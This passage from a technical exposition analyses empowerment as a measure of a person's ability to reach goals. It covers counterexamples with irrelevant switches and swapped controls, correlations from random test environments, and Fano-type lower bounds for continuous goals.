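Suppose a person can attain each of four goals with probability 0.9, and $\zeta=1$. Then $B$ is 1.37 bits, so their empowerment is at least 1.37 bits. In this sense, distinguishable futures are necessary for achieving goals, and low empowerment is a reliable sign of limited ability to achieve them. High empowerment is much weaker evidence that a person can achieve their goals, as two counterexamples show.

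In the first case, the person wants to enter one of four rooms and has three steps. The robot can either unlock the rooms or let the person flip seven switches that have nothing to do with any goal. With the switches, the person has eight effective choices at each step, including waiting, so their empowerment is $3\log_2 8=9$ bits, but they can't attain any goal. With the rooms unlocked, they can enter any room at any of the three steps or stay outside, which makes 13 trajectories and an empowerment of 3.70 bits, and they can attain every goal with certainty. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment would therefore give them the switches.

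The second counterexample shows that a person's trajectory can reveal their goal even if they never attain it. Suppose a person with two possible goals attains the one they pursue 90% of the time, and the trajectory reveals 0.9 bits about it. Someone then swaps the controls, so that pursuing either goal leads to the other's outcome. If the person keeps acting as before, the trajectory still reveals 0.9 bits, but they never attain their goal. Someone who noticed the swap could press the other button, so the example applies to people who don't understand their controls, not to ideal agents.

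Ruiz-Serra and co-authors also compared the scores in 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, the person had eight actions that led to five outcomes with random probabilities, and each outcome was one of the goals. The chain held in all 50,000 states, with averages of 0.585 bits for empowerment, 0.497 for revelation and 0.274 for $B$.

| Scores compared | Rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) | Same best state |
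|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and revelation | 0.75 | 57.8% |
| Revelation and $B$ | 0.62 | 41.8% |
| Empowerment and $B$ | 0.58 | not reported |

Two unrelated rankings of 50 states would share a best state only 2% of the time, so the scores are closer than the paper suggests when it compares their agreement on the best state to a coin flip. A correlation of 0.58 means that empowerment and $B$ put about 79% of pairs of states in the same order. The state with the highest $B$ was, on average, at the 96th percentile for revelation.

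However, the test favoured agreement. Every outcome was a goal and nobody had swapped the controls, so neither counterexample could arise. The correlations also fell as the environments grew. The correlation between empowerment and revelation fell from 0.86 with three goals and four actions to 0.70 with eight goals and twelve actions.

These results are for finitely many states, actions and goals, and the random environments have no notion of distance, so they can't show how often the scores disagree in a continuum. The upper part of the chain carries over if the mutual information is defined through finite partitions. The lower limit needs a replacement for $N$. Duchi and Wainwright (2013), in *Distance-based and continuum Fano inequalities with applications to statistical estimation*, provide one. Suppose the goal is to end within a distance $t$ of a target drawn uniformly from a region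 $\mathcal R$, and the agent succeeds with probability $q$. Their inequality then implies

$$\mathfrak{E}\ \ge\ q\log_2\frac{\lambda(\mathcal R)}{v_t}-1,$$

where $v_t$ is the largest volume within $\mathcal R$ that a ball of radius $t$ can cover. For targets in the 2 by 2 metre square and a success rate of 90%, the agent needs at least 5.3 bits if it must end within 10 centimetres of the target, and 11.3 bits if it must end within 1 centimetre.

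*Goal Revelation* also gives a lower limit for overlapping goals, based on how often the agent attains its own goal and how often its trajectory would satisfy an unrelated one by chance. The proof allows infinitely many goals, and for the same two tolerances it gives slightly stronger limits of 5.8 and 11.8 bits. Both versions depend on the tolerance and on how the targets are distributed, so someone still has to choose a measure on goals.

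The counterexample with the switches becomes more extreme in a continuous state space. A person who can set a dial exactly has infinite empowerment, even if the dial affects none of their goals. Noise makes this empowerment finite, but a sufficiently precise dial still provides more of it than four unlocked rooms.
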